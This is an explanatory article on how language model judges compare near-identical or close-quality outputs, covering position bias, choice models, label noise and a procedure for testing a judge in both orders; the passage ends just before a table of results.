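# Language models as pairwise judges of near-identical outputs, before and after fine-tuning

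## Pairwise judging and near-identical outputs

A language model judge is a language model that assesses the outputs of other models. Developers use judges to rank models, pick the best of several draft answers and supply rewards for training, mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. The practice took its present form in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. An off-the-shelf judge is a general-purpose model that relies on its prompt alone. A fine-tuned judge is trained further on example judgments, usually pairs of outputs with the better one labelled.

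Many of the comparisons developers care about involve two outputs that barely differ. The outputs may be almost the same in wording or in quality, and these two kinds of similarity are unrelated.

### What a judge receives and returns

A pairwise judge receives a question and two candidate outputs, and returns a verdict on which is better. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write this as

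$$(Q, R_1, R_2) \longrightarrow (C, \hat{V})$$

where $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two responses, $C$ is an optional written explanation and $\hat{V}$ is the verdict. A workable prompt takes a few lines:

> Which of the two answers below is more accurate and more useful to the person who asked? Reply with one character: A, B, or T for a tie.
>
> Question: {question}
>
> Answer A: {first answer}
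>
> Answer B: {second answer}

The prompt determines which verdicts a judge can give. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists a two-option mode (A or B), a three-option mode that adds a tie, and a four-option mode that splits the tie into "both good" and "both bad". The prompts in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) use the two-option mode and limit the whole reply to a single character, A or B. The model assigns a probability to each possible character before it prints one, but the printed reply is the same whether A had a probability of 51% or 99%.

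When two outputs are nearly identical, a model's judgments can depend heavily on whether the prompt allows ties. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) paired résumés with copies that lacked only one block of additional information. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of nine open-weight models called at least 94% of the pairs a tie. When the prompt forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. This is position bias, a tendency to favour one place in the prompt regardless of content, and it could mislead a hiring audit. The forced choices produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator, which would normally suggest severe discrimination, but the effect disappeared when ties were allowed.

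A pointwise judge scores one output at a time, for instance from 1 to 10, so comparing two outputs means comparing scores from separate calls. This takes fewer calls than pairwise judging when there are many candidates. Scoring $n$ outputs takes $n$ calls, while comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$, which is 6 calls for 4 outputs and 120 for 16. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of pairwise calls.

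When a model scores each output separately, the scores are coarse. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 pairs, the separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, but the same model called a tie on only 3.9% when it compared the two outputs directly. Among the pairs with tied scores but a clear winner in the reference labels, direct comparison picked that winner 78.5% of the time. So the model could often detect differences that its scores didn't show.

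However, a tie is sometimes the better answer. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five judges assessed 403 matched pairs of responses for how appropriately they used a person's history. Pointwise scores put the better response ahead in 63.0% of pairs and tied on 35.9%, leaving about 1% in the wrong order. Pairwise comparison reached 89.0% accuracy, so it missed about one pair in nine. Breaking the pointwise ties at random would have given about 81%, so pairwise comparison is still more accurate overall, but some of its extra verdicts are wrong. Pointwise scoring can also do better when tokens are limited. With a fixed token budget and four candidates per prompt, Landesberg found that a full round of pairwise comparisons did worse than pointwise scoring.

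A reward model also handles one output at a time, but it prints no text. It is a network that maps a prompt and a response to a single number, and its training data are pairs with a known winner. The usual training loss, as *GRAM* (2025) gives it, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_a$ is the preferred response, $y_b$ is the other one, $r$ is the model's number and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss pushes the preferred response's number above the other's. If two responses get 2.1 and 1.4, the difference of 0.7 corresponds to a 67% chance that the first is the preferred one. Adding 100 to both numbers would change nothing. For that reason, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, a reward of 2.1 taken alone has no meaning as a probability that the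 answer is correct.

*GRAM* also describes generative reward models, which are language models that receive two responses and print A or B. Such a model is effectively a fine-tuned pairwise judge, so the two terms overlap.

### Four kinds of close pair

Consider two sentences of medical advice:

> An adult may take at most 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours.
>
> An adult may take at most 8 g of paracetamol in 24 hours.

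The two sentences differ by one character, but the first gives the standard limit and following the second could damage someone's liver. Any measure of shared wording would rate them as nearly identical, even though they give very different advice.

Two outputs form a near-duplicate pair when their wording is almost the same, whatever the difference in quality. They form a close-quality pair when they are about equally good, whatever the wording. A close pair is near-duplicate, close in quality, or both. Four kinds come up again and again in research on judges, and the same question about paracetamol can illustrate all of them:

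| Kind of pair | Output A | Output B | Wording | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples from one model | Adults can take up to 4 g a day. Leave at least four hours between doses. | Adults can take up to 4 g a day. Check whether your cold remedy contains it too. | Often similar | Unknown until someone checks |
| A text and a copy with one planted error | An adult may take at most 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours. | An adult may take at most 8 g of paracetamol in 24 hours. | Almost the same | Far apart |
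| Two phrasings of one message | An adult may take at most 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours. | In any 24-hour period, adults should stop at 4 g of paracetamol. | Different | Equal |
| Two identical texts | An adult may take at most 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours. | An adult may take at most 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours. | The same | Equal |

Pairs of responses sampled from one model are easy to produce and often hard to label, but they can also differ widely in quality. Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on each question with some randomness and noted that even humans could not always tell the answers apart. Singh and colleagues also drew both responses from one model, but kept only pairs in which just one response reached the right final answer. The responses in these pairs are similar in style, so style gives a judge little help, but they differ as much as possible in correctness.

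Someone who builds a pair by planting an error in one output knows which output is worse and why. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o expand a known correct answer into three to five sentences, then write a counterpart with one of four faults, which were an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim, or a missing qualification. They used a separate GPT-4o call to rate how subtle each fault was and had the obvious ones rewritten up to three times, which left 2,092 pairs. Accuracy on pairs like these depends partly on which model planted the errors. With a second generator, the judges' accuracy changed, but their ranking mostly stayed the same.

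A language model judge should call a tie between two phrasings of the same message, but often doesn't. It can give a firm, repeatable verdict even when the two are equal in quality. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and in plain prose, then subtracted the share of verdicts for prose from the share for markdown, so that zero meant no overall preference. Four of the judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a subsample, two human annotators preferred the markdown version only 57% of the time on average.

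Identical texts serve as a control, since the only correct verdict is a tie and any lean must come from position. Judges generally pass this control. Zheng and colleagues got a tie every time, and in Soumik's test the lean towards either position never exceeded 0.04. But passing doesn't show that a judge will ignore position when the texts differ slightly, because noticing that two texts are the same is much easier than weighing a small difference between them. The judges in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) also called every identical pair a tie, yet their verdicts changed with the order when one of the two texts contained something that looked like citations.

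### Where close pairs arise

Best-of-n selection means sampling $n$ outputs from a model for one prompt and keeping the one a judge prefers. The candidates all answer the same prompt and usually come from the same model, so they are usually similar. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the 0.90 candidate, while a judge that ties all four leaves the choice to chance, which lowers the expected quality to about 0.74. Nearly all the gain comes from finding the 0.90 candidate, and confusing the 0.70 and 0.69 candidates makes almost no difference. But the best candidate may not *read* differently from the rest if its advantage is one correct digit.

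Reinforcement learning creates many close pairs. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, a judge or reward model rates them, and training shifts the model towards the responses with higher ratings. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the group's average rating from each rating and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), on image generation, explains that this division magnifies small differences between similar outputs. If three similar images are rated 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803, the training signal is the same as for ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so a difference that may be pure noise affects the model as much as a real one.

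The proposed remedy is to compare the outputs in pairs and use each one's win rate as its reward. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) also tests this scheme for long-form writing. Win rates don't bunch together the way scores do, but if the judge is guessing on close pairs, the model trains on those guesses.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a production judge that compared each response with a fixed "anchor" response from another model and returned one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. Pointwise scores had covered only about a quarter of the reward range within each group, and the pairwise verdicts worked better. Anchors that were too weak gave no useful signal because the model in training beat them from the start, so the developers had to pick stronger ones. Useful training pairs of this sort therefore tend to be close in quality by design,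 even when the two texts share almost no wording.

The third setting compares two versions of one model, such as before and after a change to its training. Both versions answer the same prompts, a judge picks a winner on each, and the developer reports a win rate. Improvements at this stage are often small. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 60 published improvements based on pointwise scores and found a median of 0.28 points on a 0–5 scale, while the smallest differences the benchmarks could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Pairwise judging separated systems far more reliably, but it also favored whichever system's answer came first by 8.6 percentage points, more than the median win-rate gain in the papers Anand checked. As a control, Anand drew extra sets of answers from twelve systems without changing their configuration, so the true difference was zero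 and any difference the judges measured was error.

A win rate over many prompts can be accurate even when individual verdicts are unreliable, because errors that don't favor either side average out. After tuning against human ratings, Reflection AI's judge predicted that Beam would beat a rival model 56.5% of the time, and the rate from human raters was 56.3%. Best-of-n selection doesn't benefit from this averaging, because the choice for each prompt depends on only a few verdicts.

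### What makes a verdict correct

To say that a judge is accurate, one needs a label that names the better output, and labels come from three kinds of source.

The cleanest way to label a pair is to use a question with a checkable answer. Singh and colleagues used olympiad-style mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions with known solutions, marked each response right or wrong, and paired a right one with a wrong one. These labels are hard to dispute, but they cover only the final answer, so they can't rank a clear correct solution above a muddled correct one.

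Human preference covers everything else, but annotators disagree. Reflection AI had five annotators rate each pair and took the mean of the three who agreed most. Discarding the other two ratings makes the label more stable but hides how much the annotators disagreed. Errors and disagreement in labels are called label noise, and one would expect the most noise in pairs of similar quality.

The third source is recorded behaviour, which doesn't require anyone to give an opinion. A charity might send the same email to random halves of its mailing list under different subject lines, and label the line that got more opens as the better one. The label then reflects the outcome the charity cares about. But when the two lines are phrasings of one message, the difference in open rates may be so small that another mailing would reverse it.

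Human labels have a further problem if the annotators could not answer "tie". *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that forced choices cannot reveal how many pairs were really ties. Suppose annotators choose the first output in 60% of pairs. The first output may have been better in those 60% and worse in the rest, with no ties. Or it may have been better in 40% and worse in 20%, with annotators splitting the remaining 40%, which were ties, evenly. Both cases produce the same data, but in the second no judge could do better than guess on the tied pairs.

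A judge that must choose A or B will match the label half the time on average if it guesses at random. It will do the same by always answering A if the better output comes first in half the pairs. An accuracy of 50% therefore shows no ability to judge, and a judge that knew the answer for half the pairs and guessed on the rest would average 75%. If the judge can also declare a tie, guessing at random among the three verdicts matches the label a third of the time on average.

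## Why small differences are hard to judge

A judge that can barely tell two outputs apart does only slightly better than guessing, so other factors, such as position, determine many of its verdicts. A simple model of choice illustrates how large these effects can be. It doesn't describe the computation inside a language model, although researchers do fit versions of it to real verdicts.

### A model of one verdict

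The model uses log-odds. If a judge picks the first output with probability $p$, the log-odds of that choice are $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and −1 to 27%. The logistic function from the reward-model loss above converts log-odds back into a probability.

Let $d$ be the difference in quality that the judge perceives, positive when it favours the output that really is better. Let $b$ be the pull of position, positive when it favours the output shown first. The log-odds of choosing the first output are then

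$$b + d \ \text{ when the better output is first,} \qquad b - d \ \text{ when it is second.}$$

With $b = 0$, this is the Bradley–Terry model (1952), which gives each option a score and sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference between the two scores, $d$. In Louis Thurstone's older model (1927), errors occur because the impression each option makes varies from one occasion to the next, and the chooser takes whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. A small difference is hard to judge because this random variation often outweighs it. Thurstone's variation follows a normal curve, but the two models give very similar probabilities.

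The position term isn't new either. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates one for each judge and traces the idea to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. Its size varies a lot between judges. *BayesJudge* reports fitted values of about −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35 for three judges, where a negative value favours the second output. A position term with a magnitude of 1.5 is therefore realistic for an example.

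| $d$ | $b$ | Correct when better output is first | Correct when better output is second | Accuracy | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 88% | 27% | 57.5% | 24% |
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 99% | 82% | 90% | 81% |

The accuracy column assumes the better output comes first in half the pairs. The last column shows consistent accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the correct output in both orders. This column assumes the two verdicts are independent.

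In the second row, the log-odds of choosing the first output are 2 when that output is the better one and 1 when it is the worse one. The judge therefore picks the first output 88% of the time when it is better and 73% of the time when it is worse. This makes the judge right 88% and 27% of the time, or 57.5% averaged over the two orders.

Position bias lowers the judge's accuracy by just under five points on both the close pair ($d = 0.5$) and the easy pair ($d = 3$). But that loss is about two-fifths of the judge's advantage over guessing on the close pair, and only about a ninth on the easy pair. The contrast is clearer in consistent accuracy, which is 24% on the close pair and 81% on the easy pair.

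Real judges show broadly the same pattern. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) compared scores from GPT-4.1-nano with labels from the stronger GPT-5. When a base system was paired with a near-clone, the scores tied on 12 of 14 pairs of answers and contradicted the labels on the other two. When it was paired with a deliberately unhelpful system, the scores tied on 2 of 20 pairs and agreed with the labels on the other 18. These samples are small, and the scores are pointwise rather than from direct comparisons. In a larger set of pairs, which reused the same 480 answers many times, the scores agreed with the labels on 73.6% of untied pairs, and on 82.0% when the labels were far apart.

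### What averaging over both orders recovers

The judge in the table chooses at random according to its probabilities. A deterministic judge always prints the more probable letter. If $b$ is larger than $d$, both $b + d$ and $b - d$ are positive, so the deterministic judge picks the first output in both orders, whichever output is better. It is then right on exactly half the pairs, the same accuracy as a judge that cannot detect any difference.

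The probabilities still hold the missing information. With $b = 1.5$ and $d = 0.5$, the first output gets 88% when it is the better one and 73% when it is the worse one. To extract $d$, restate both results as log-odds for the better output. These are $b + d$ when it comes first and $d - b$ when it comes second, and their average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(b + d) + (d - b)\big] = d.$$

Here the two values are 2 and −1, which average 0.5. Averaging cancels the position bias, however strong it is, but it requires the probabilities, because the judge prints the same letter in both orders.

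Averaging the probabilities instead of the log-odds makes the difference look smaller. The better output's 88% and 27% average 57.5%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.30 instead of 0.5. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this shrinkage for pairs close in quality. The apparent difference is about $1 - D^2$ times the real one, where $D = \tanh(b/2)$ is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good outputs than the second. For $b = 1.5$ the factor is 0.60. In the paper's measurements of 15 real judges, the shrinkage closely matched this prediction.

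Either average picks the same winner, but the distinction matters for measuring how sensitive a judge is to quality. When Liu and colleagues corrected for answer position, the estimated sensitivity of one judge, Llama-4-Scout, rose from 0.36 to 0.67. Another judge picked the first answer in more than 99% of swapped comparisons, and its corrected estimate showed no sensitivity. A strong position bias can therefore hide a judge's sensitivity to quality, but a judge with that bias may also have none.

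Even a perfect correction recovers only the difference that the judge detects. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains why position is a special case. The order can change while the two outputs stay the same, so the data can separate the effect of order from everything else. Length and bullet points are part of the output, so the comparisons alone can't distinguish a preference for them from a preference for quality. The judges that preferred markdown in Soumik's test would still prefer it no matter how often the order was swapped.

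### Large differences that barely register

A small $d$ need not mean that the outputs are close in quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models human raters with a formula of the same shape, in which

$$d = a \times g,$$

where $g$ is the true difference in quality and $a$ is the attention that the rater gives to it. A comparison can be hard because $g$ is small, as with two phrasings of one message. It can also be hard because $a$ is small, as when a leaflet gives 8 g of paracetamol where it should give 4 g and the reader skims past the digit. Either way the votes come out near 50–50, so an even split doesn't show that two outputs are equally good. Reliable answers also become expensive. Xing shows that the number of labels needed to tell which output is better grows as $1/d^2$, so halving the perceived difference quadruples the labels.

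Length is one reason $a$ can be small for a language model judge. The wrong dose may be a single token among a thousand, and the other tokens can also influence the verdict. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted faults in the work of research agents and compared judges that read a whole report with judges that saw the affected step or passage directly. Local faults, such as missing evidence, were easier to catch in the short passage. Other faults, such as drifting off the topic, were easier to catch in the whole report, so shortening the text doesn't always help.

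The judge may also not know enough to recognise the error. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested models on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. They showed each note on its own and asked whether it contained an error. Random answers would get both notes right in about 25% of pairs, but 13 of 15 open-weight models averaged less. Many of them strongly favoured one answer. Gemma 3-4B, for example, flagged 94% of the notes with an error but cleared only 7% of those without one.

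The models often found the right sentence but could not judge it. On one English test set, when a model flagged both notes as faulty, the evidence it had to quote from the faulty note matched the sentence containing the error in about 70% of cases. Medical training improved results for four of the five models tested with and without it. Gemma 3-27B, for example, judged both notes correctly in 10.2% of pairs, and its medical version did so in 23.1%. These models are well behind the current frontier, and none could compare the two notes side by side, as a pairwise judge can.

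In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes came from accepting a wrong answer. When a judge accepts both outputs in a pairwise comparison, its $d$ is near zero, so position or style settles the verdict.

The results on clinical notes are also a reason for caution about the 24% in the table, which assumes independent verdicts and the same $b$ for every pair. If $b$ varies, the pairs with the strongest pull tend to produce one right verdict and one wrong one, so consistent accuracy falls below the product of the two average accuracies. If $d$ varies instead, consistent accuracy rises above that product. Zhang and Beheshti found a shortfall on the clinical notes in all 60 combinations of model and test set. On average, the models got both notes right only 0.73 times as often as expected under independence.

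### Criteria that shift

The model so far gives each pair one fixed $d$. But two answers can differ in several ways, and a judge whose prompt doesn't rank the criteria may weigh them differently each time. Suppose that in half its runs a judge gives most weight to accuracy and perceives a difference of 2 in favour of the better answer. In the other half it gives most weight to brevity and perceives a difference of 1 in favour of the worse one. With no position bias, it is right 88% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. The average is 57.5%, as in the position example, but here swapping the outputs would not help.

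A judge's criteria can also change from pair to pair, which *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls "situational preference". For example, a judge could prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity, and C to A for tone. Each verdict might be repeatable, but the three together can't be turned into a consistent ranking.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found inconsistencies of this sort in seven open-weight models. They had the models repeatedly compare city populations, isotope half-lives, jokes, and, in moral dilemmas, people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model had one ranking plus independent noise, its choices would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates.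 The models violated this rule more than chance could explain, even with the prompt and the order fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted their choices better than a single ranking did. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, but the jokes required about three.

A rival explanation is that some pairs are easier to compare than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) shows that choice models that allow for this can break strong transitivity while keeping a single ranking, but can't produce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Chawla and colleagues report at least one such cycle, so ease of comparison can't be the whole explanation. They didn't test pairs of model outputs, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to judging.

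### Errors in the labels

Some of the apparent difficulty of close pairs comes from the labels. If a judge is right with probability $q$, the labels are right with probability $\ell$, and the errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$m = q\ell + (1 - q)(1 - \ell).$$

The first term covers pairs where the judge and the label are both right. The second covers pairs where both are wrong, which count as agreement because there are only two answers. A judge that is right 90% of the time, tested on labels that are right 70% of the time, scores $0.63 + 0.03 = 66\%$, while a perfect judge would score 70%.

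Label noise also makes judges look more alike. If 70% of the labels are correct and the judges' errors are independent of the label errors, a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 66% and one that is right 80% of the time scores 62%, so a real gap of ten points shrinks to four. In general, the gap is multiplied by $2\ell - 1$, where $\ell$ is the fraction of labels that are correct. Someone who knows $\ell$ can calculate a judge's true accuracy $q$ from its measured score $m$ with $q = (m + \ell - 1)/(2\ell - 1)$, but only if the errors are independent. They may well not be, since a confident tone or tidy formatting can mislead annotators and judges alike. If all the errors of the judge that is right 90% of the time fell on pairs with wrong labels, it would score 80% instead of 66%, and if none did, it would score 60%.

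The choice model applies to annotators too. An annotator who perceives a difference of 0.85 is right about 70% of the time, and less often when the perceived difference is smaller. Pairs with a planted error don't have this problem, so a low score on them is much stronger evidence about the judge's ability.

### When similarity helps

It would be natural to conclude that similar outputs are always harder to compare. Choice theory suggests otherwise, provided that the difference in quality stays the same. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give an example with phone plans:

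| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|
| X | $11.00 | $3.45 |
| Y | $10.95 | $4.45 |
| Z | $32.00 | $1.60 |

X and Y are easy to compare because their monthly fees are nearly equal and X is cheaper for anyone who uses more than 0.05 GB. Z and Y are harder to compare because which one is cheaper depends on whether the customer uses more than about 7.4 GB. In Shubatt and Yang's model, two options are easier to compare when their difference in value is large relative to how dissimilar they are. Their experiments supported this, as participants were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated question when it involved the hardest trade-offs than when it involved the easiest.

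The two kinds of paracetamol pair differ in the same way. In the pair with a planted error, the outputs are identical except for one digit. In the pair sampled from one model, both outputs give the same limit, but one also warns about the gap between doses and the other about cold remedies, so a judge has to decide which warning matters more.

Thurstone's model expresses the cancellation as a correlation. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of two options, $\tau$ is the spread of the noise in each impression and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two noises, the first option wins with probability

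$$\Phi\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\tau\sqrt{2(1 - \rho)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Suppose that a reader happens to like the opening paragraph today. If both texts share that paragraph, both benefit, and the comparison is unaffected. A higher $\rho$ makes the denominator smaller, so the same difference in quality produces a more lopsided result.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The Arena's ranking uses Bradley–Terry scores, which assume that log-odds add up along a chain. If A's log-odds against B are 0.4 and B's against C are 0.3, A's against C must be 0.7. This assumption follows from Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available.

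That rule failed for related models. In votes between two versions of one model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other pairs of models from the same lab. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. In votes from a year later, the multipliers were also above 1, at 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 respectively.

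Similarity of wording tracked the effect better than similarity of meaning did. In the newer data, whether two models belonged to the same family added almost no information beyond how similarly their answers were worded, but in the older data it still mattered. Large differences in length made votes less decisive.

The main analysis dropped ties, which made up 44% of votes between versions of one model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. When ties were counted as half a win for each side, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. So voters often can't choose between near-copies, but those who do choose agree on the winner more than the scores predict.

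Bakshi and colleagues present this as evidence against Xing's account, which they take to predict less decisive votes on pairs that are hard to tell apart. The evidence and the account are compatible if attention depends on how visible a difference is. Shared text may draw attention to the few differences between two short answers, but make a single wrong digit harder to notice when the answers are long.

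The benefit is also modest. Related models in the Arena differ by about 0.5 in log-odds on average, and multiplying that by 1.37 raises the stronger model's expected win rate from 62% to about 66%. Similar outputs are often closer in quality too, and that smaller gap can easily outweigh the gain. Arena votes also record preferences and have no answer key, so a decisive vote isn't necessarily correct.

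The evidence for language model judges is weaker. Bakshi and colleagues had four judges choose among three answers, to see whether a near-copy of one answer would take votes mainly from the answer it copied. It did when choices were pooled over 200 prompts, where the odds of judges choosing the unrelated answer over the copied one rose by about 10%. Within a single prompt the shift was about 3%, small enough to be chance, though two of the four judges showed a clear effect. The smaller figure is the relevant one for best-of-n selection, which always compares answers to a single prompt. The test also measured how votes moved between answers, not whether the judges were more accurate on similar ones.

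The human votes can help a developer compare a new version of a model with the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two related models were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 points, and more votes would reduce the error further. An estimate from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes were used.

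## Testing a judge for position bias

A single verdict can't reveal position bias, because a judge that picks the output shown first may be responding to its quality or to its position. In the log-odds model of the previous section, verdicts from one order reveal only the sum of the position bias and the perceived difference in quality. Verdicts from the swapped order are needed to separate the two. *BayesJudge* proves a version of this result and checks it on simulated judges with a known bias. The estimated bias settled near the true value when both orders were used, but stayed far from it when only one was used.

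### Running the test

The test pairs should resemble the ones the judge will decide in use. Near-duplicate pairs and close-quality pairs belong in separate groups, since a judge could be steady on one kind and erratic on the other, and a pooled figure would hide this. The test then has four parts:

1. Run every pair in both orders with the same prompt and settings, and translate each printed letter back into the output it stands for.
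2. Repeat some of the runs unchanged. Turn off response caching first, because a cached reply makes any judge look perfectly stable.
3. Add identical pairs, with ties allowed. If the judge must choose A or B, these pairs say little about a deterministic judge. Swapping two identical texts leaves the prompt as it was, so the judge has to print the same letter again.
4. Add pairs with an obvious winner, such as a good answer and a reply to some other question. Put the winner first in half of them.

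Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (a different paper from Soumik's *Judging the Judges*), sort the results of a swap by the two letters the judge prints:

| Original order | Swapped order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Same output both times |
| B | A | Same output both times |
| Tie | Tie | Consistent tie |
| A | A | Favours the first position |
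| B | B | Favours the second position |
| A in one order, a tie in the other | | Favours the first position |
| B in one order, a tie in the other | | Favours the second position |

A judge that prints A both before and after the two outputs are swapped has picked a different output each time, even though the repeated letter looks consistent in a log file.

### What to calculate

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same output in both orders. Shi and colleagues also count a tie in both orders as consistent. Consistent accuracy counts only the pairs where the repeated choice is also correct, so unlike position consistency, it requires labels.

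Suppose a judge with no tie option sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the correct output both times on 50 pairs and the wrong output both times on 10. On the other 40, it picks a different output when the order is swapped. Position consistency is 60%, and consistent accuracy is 50%. Each flipped pair yields one right and one wrong verdict, so 140 of the 200 verdicts are right, and someone who ran each pair once in a random order would measure about 70% accuracy. The judge is right on 50 of the 60 pairs where its verdict held, or 83%.

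All of these figures describe the same 200 verdicts. A user who runs each pair once should expect the 70% figure. The 83% figure excludes the flipped pairs, which probably include many of the close pairs that made the test necessary. A report that gives the 83% should therefore also say that it covers 60% of the pairs.

Judges with no ability to assess quality provide the baselines:

| Judge | Single-order accuracy | Position consistency | Consistent accuracy | Accuracy where consistent |
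|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70% | 60% | 50% | 83% |
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first output | 50% | 0% | 0% | No such pairs |
| Always picks the longer output | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the correct output comes first in half the runs and that length is unrelated to quality. Under those conditions, a judge that always picks the longer output has perfect position consistency and the same consistent accuracy as the judge in the example. But it gets 50 pairs wrong in both orders, compared with 10 for the example judge, so consistency alone is not evidence that a judge is right.

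With only 100 pairs, a measured consistency of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which barely excludes the 50% expected from a judge that picks at random.

Position consistency also leaves out the direction of the flips. Shi and colleagues measure direction with preference fairness, which runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first output to +1 for one that always picks the second. Their formula multiplies several counts and rescales the result, but for two outputs it simplifies to

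$$\text{PF} = \frac{S - F}{n},$$

where $F$ is the number of pairs on which the judge favours the first position, $S$ is the number on which it favours the second, and $n$ is the number of all pairs. If 30 of the 40 flips in the example favour the first position and 10 favour the second, preference fairness is −0.20. A value of 0 can mean that the judge never flips. It can also mean that it flips constantly and the two directions cancel, so preference fairness needs position consistency beside it.

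Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, instead report how far the share of verdicts for the first output is from one half. In the example, the first output wins 120 of 200 verdicts, so the distance is 0.10. When there are no ties, this distance is always half the size of preference fairness, so 0.10 on this scale and 0.20 on the preference fairness scale indicate the same amount of bias.

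### Separating order from chance

A judge that samples its replies can change its verdict even when nothing in the prompt has changed. Repeated runs measure this. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines the flip rate of a pair over $N$ runs as

$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A,\, n_B,\, n_{\text{tie}})}{N},$$

where the three counts are the number of runs that ended in each verdict. If 50 runs give 40 verdicts for one output, 8 for the other and 2 ties, the flip rate is 20%. Repetition stability, the measure that Shi and colleagues use, is the share of runs that give the most common verdict, averaged over all pairs, so it equals one minus the average flip rate.

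The baseline for both measures depends on the number of runs. With three runs and two options, at least two verdicts must agree, so a judge that picks at random has an average repetition stability of 0.75. With 50 runs, its stability falls to about 0.56. A stability of 0.85 from three runs is therefore only 0.10 above the random baseline.

Repeating runs in the same order also helps to interpret the results of a swap. A judge with no position bias might pick the better output 90% of the time in either order. Two of its verdicts on the same pair would then agree 82% of the time, so its position consistency would be 82%. A tester who never repeated a run would wrongly attribute the 18% disagreement to order. The effect of order is how much more often verdicts disagree after a swap than between unchanged runs.

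*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) makes this comparison for changes to the wording of the judge's instructions. It warns that when a judge often disagrees with itself, a change can't lower its agreement much further, so subtracting its noise makes it look insensitive to the change. The paper reports every result but interprets only those where the judge agrees with itself at least 90% of the time. The same caution makes sense when testing the effect of order.

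### Results across judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran the swap test on pairs of GPT-3.5 answers that people could not always tell apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the verdicts that changed favoured whichever answer came first. Those models are no longer in use, but the test has changed little.

Shi and colleagues extended the test to 15 judges and over 150,000 verdicts. They used the MT-Bench questions from Zheng and colleagues and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. The judges compared each answer with a fixed baseline, which for MT-Bench was the output of an older model, Vicuna-13B, and for DevBench was human work. The table shows four of the 15 judges and Llama 4 Scout, one of seven further models in an appendix.

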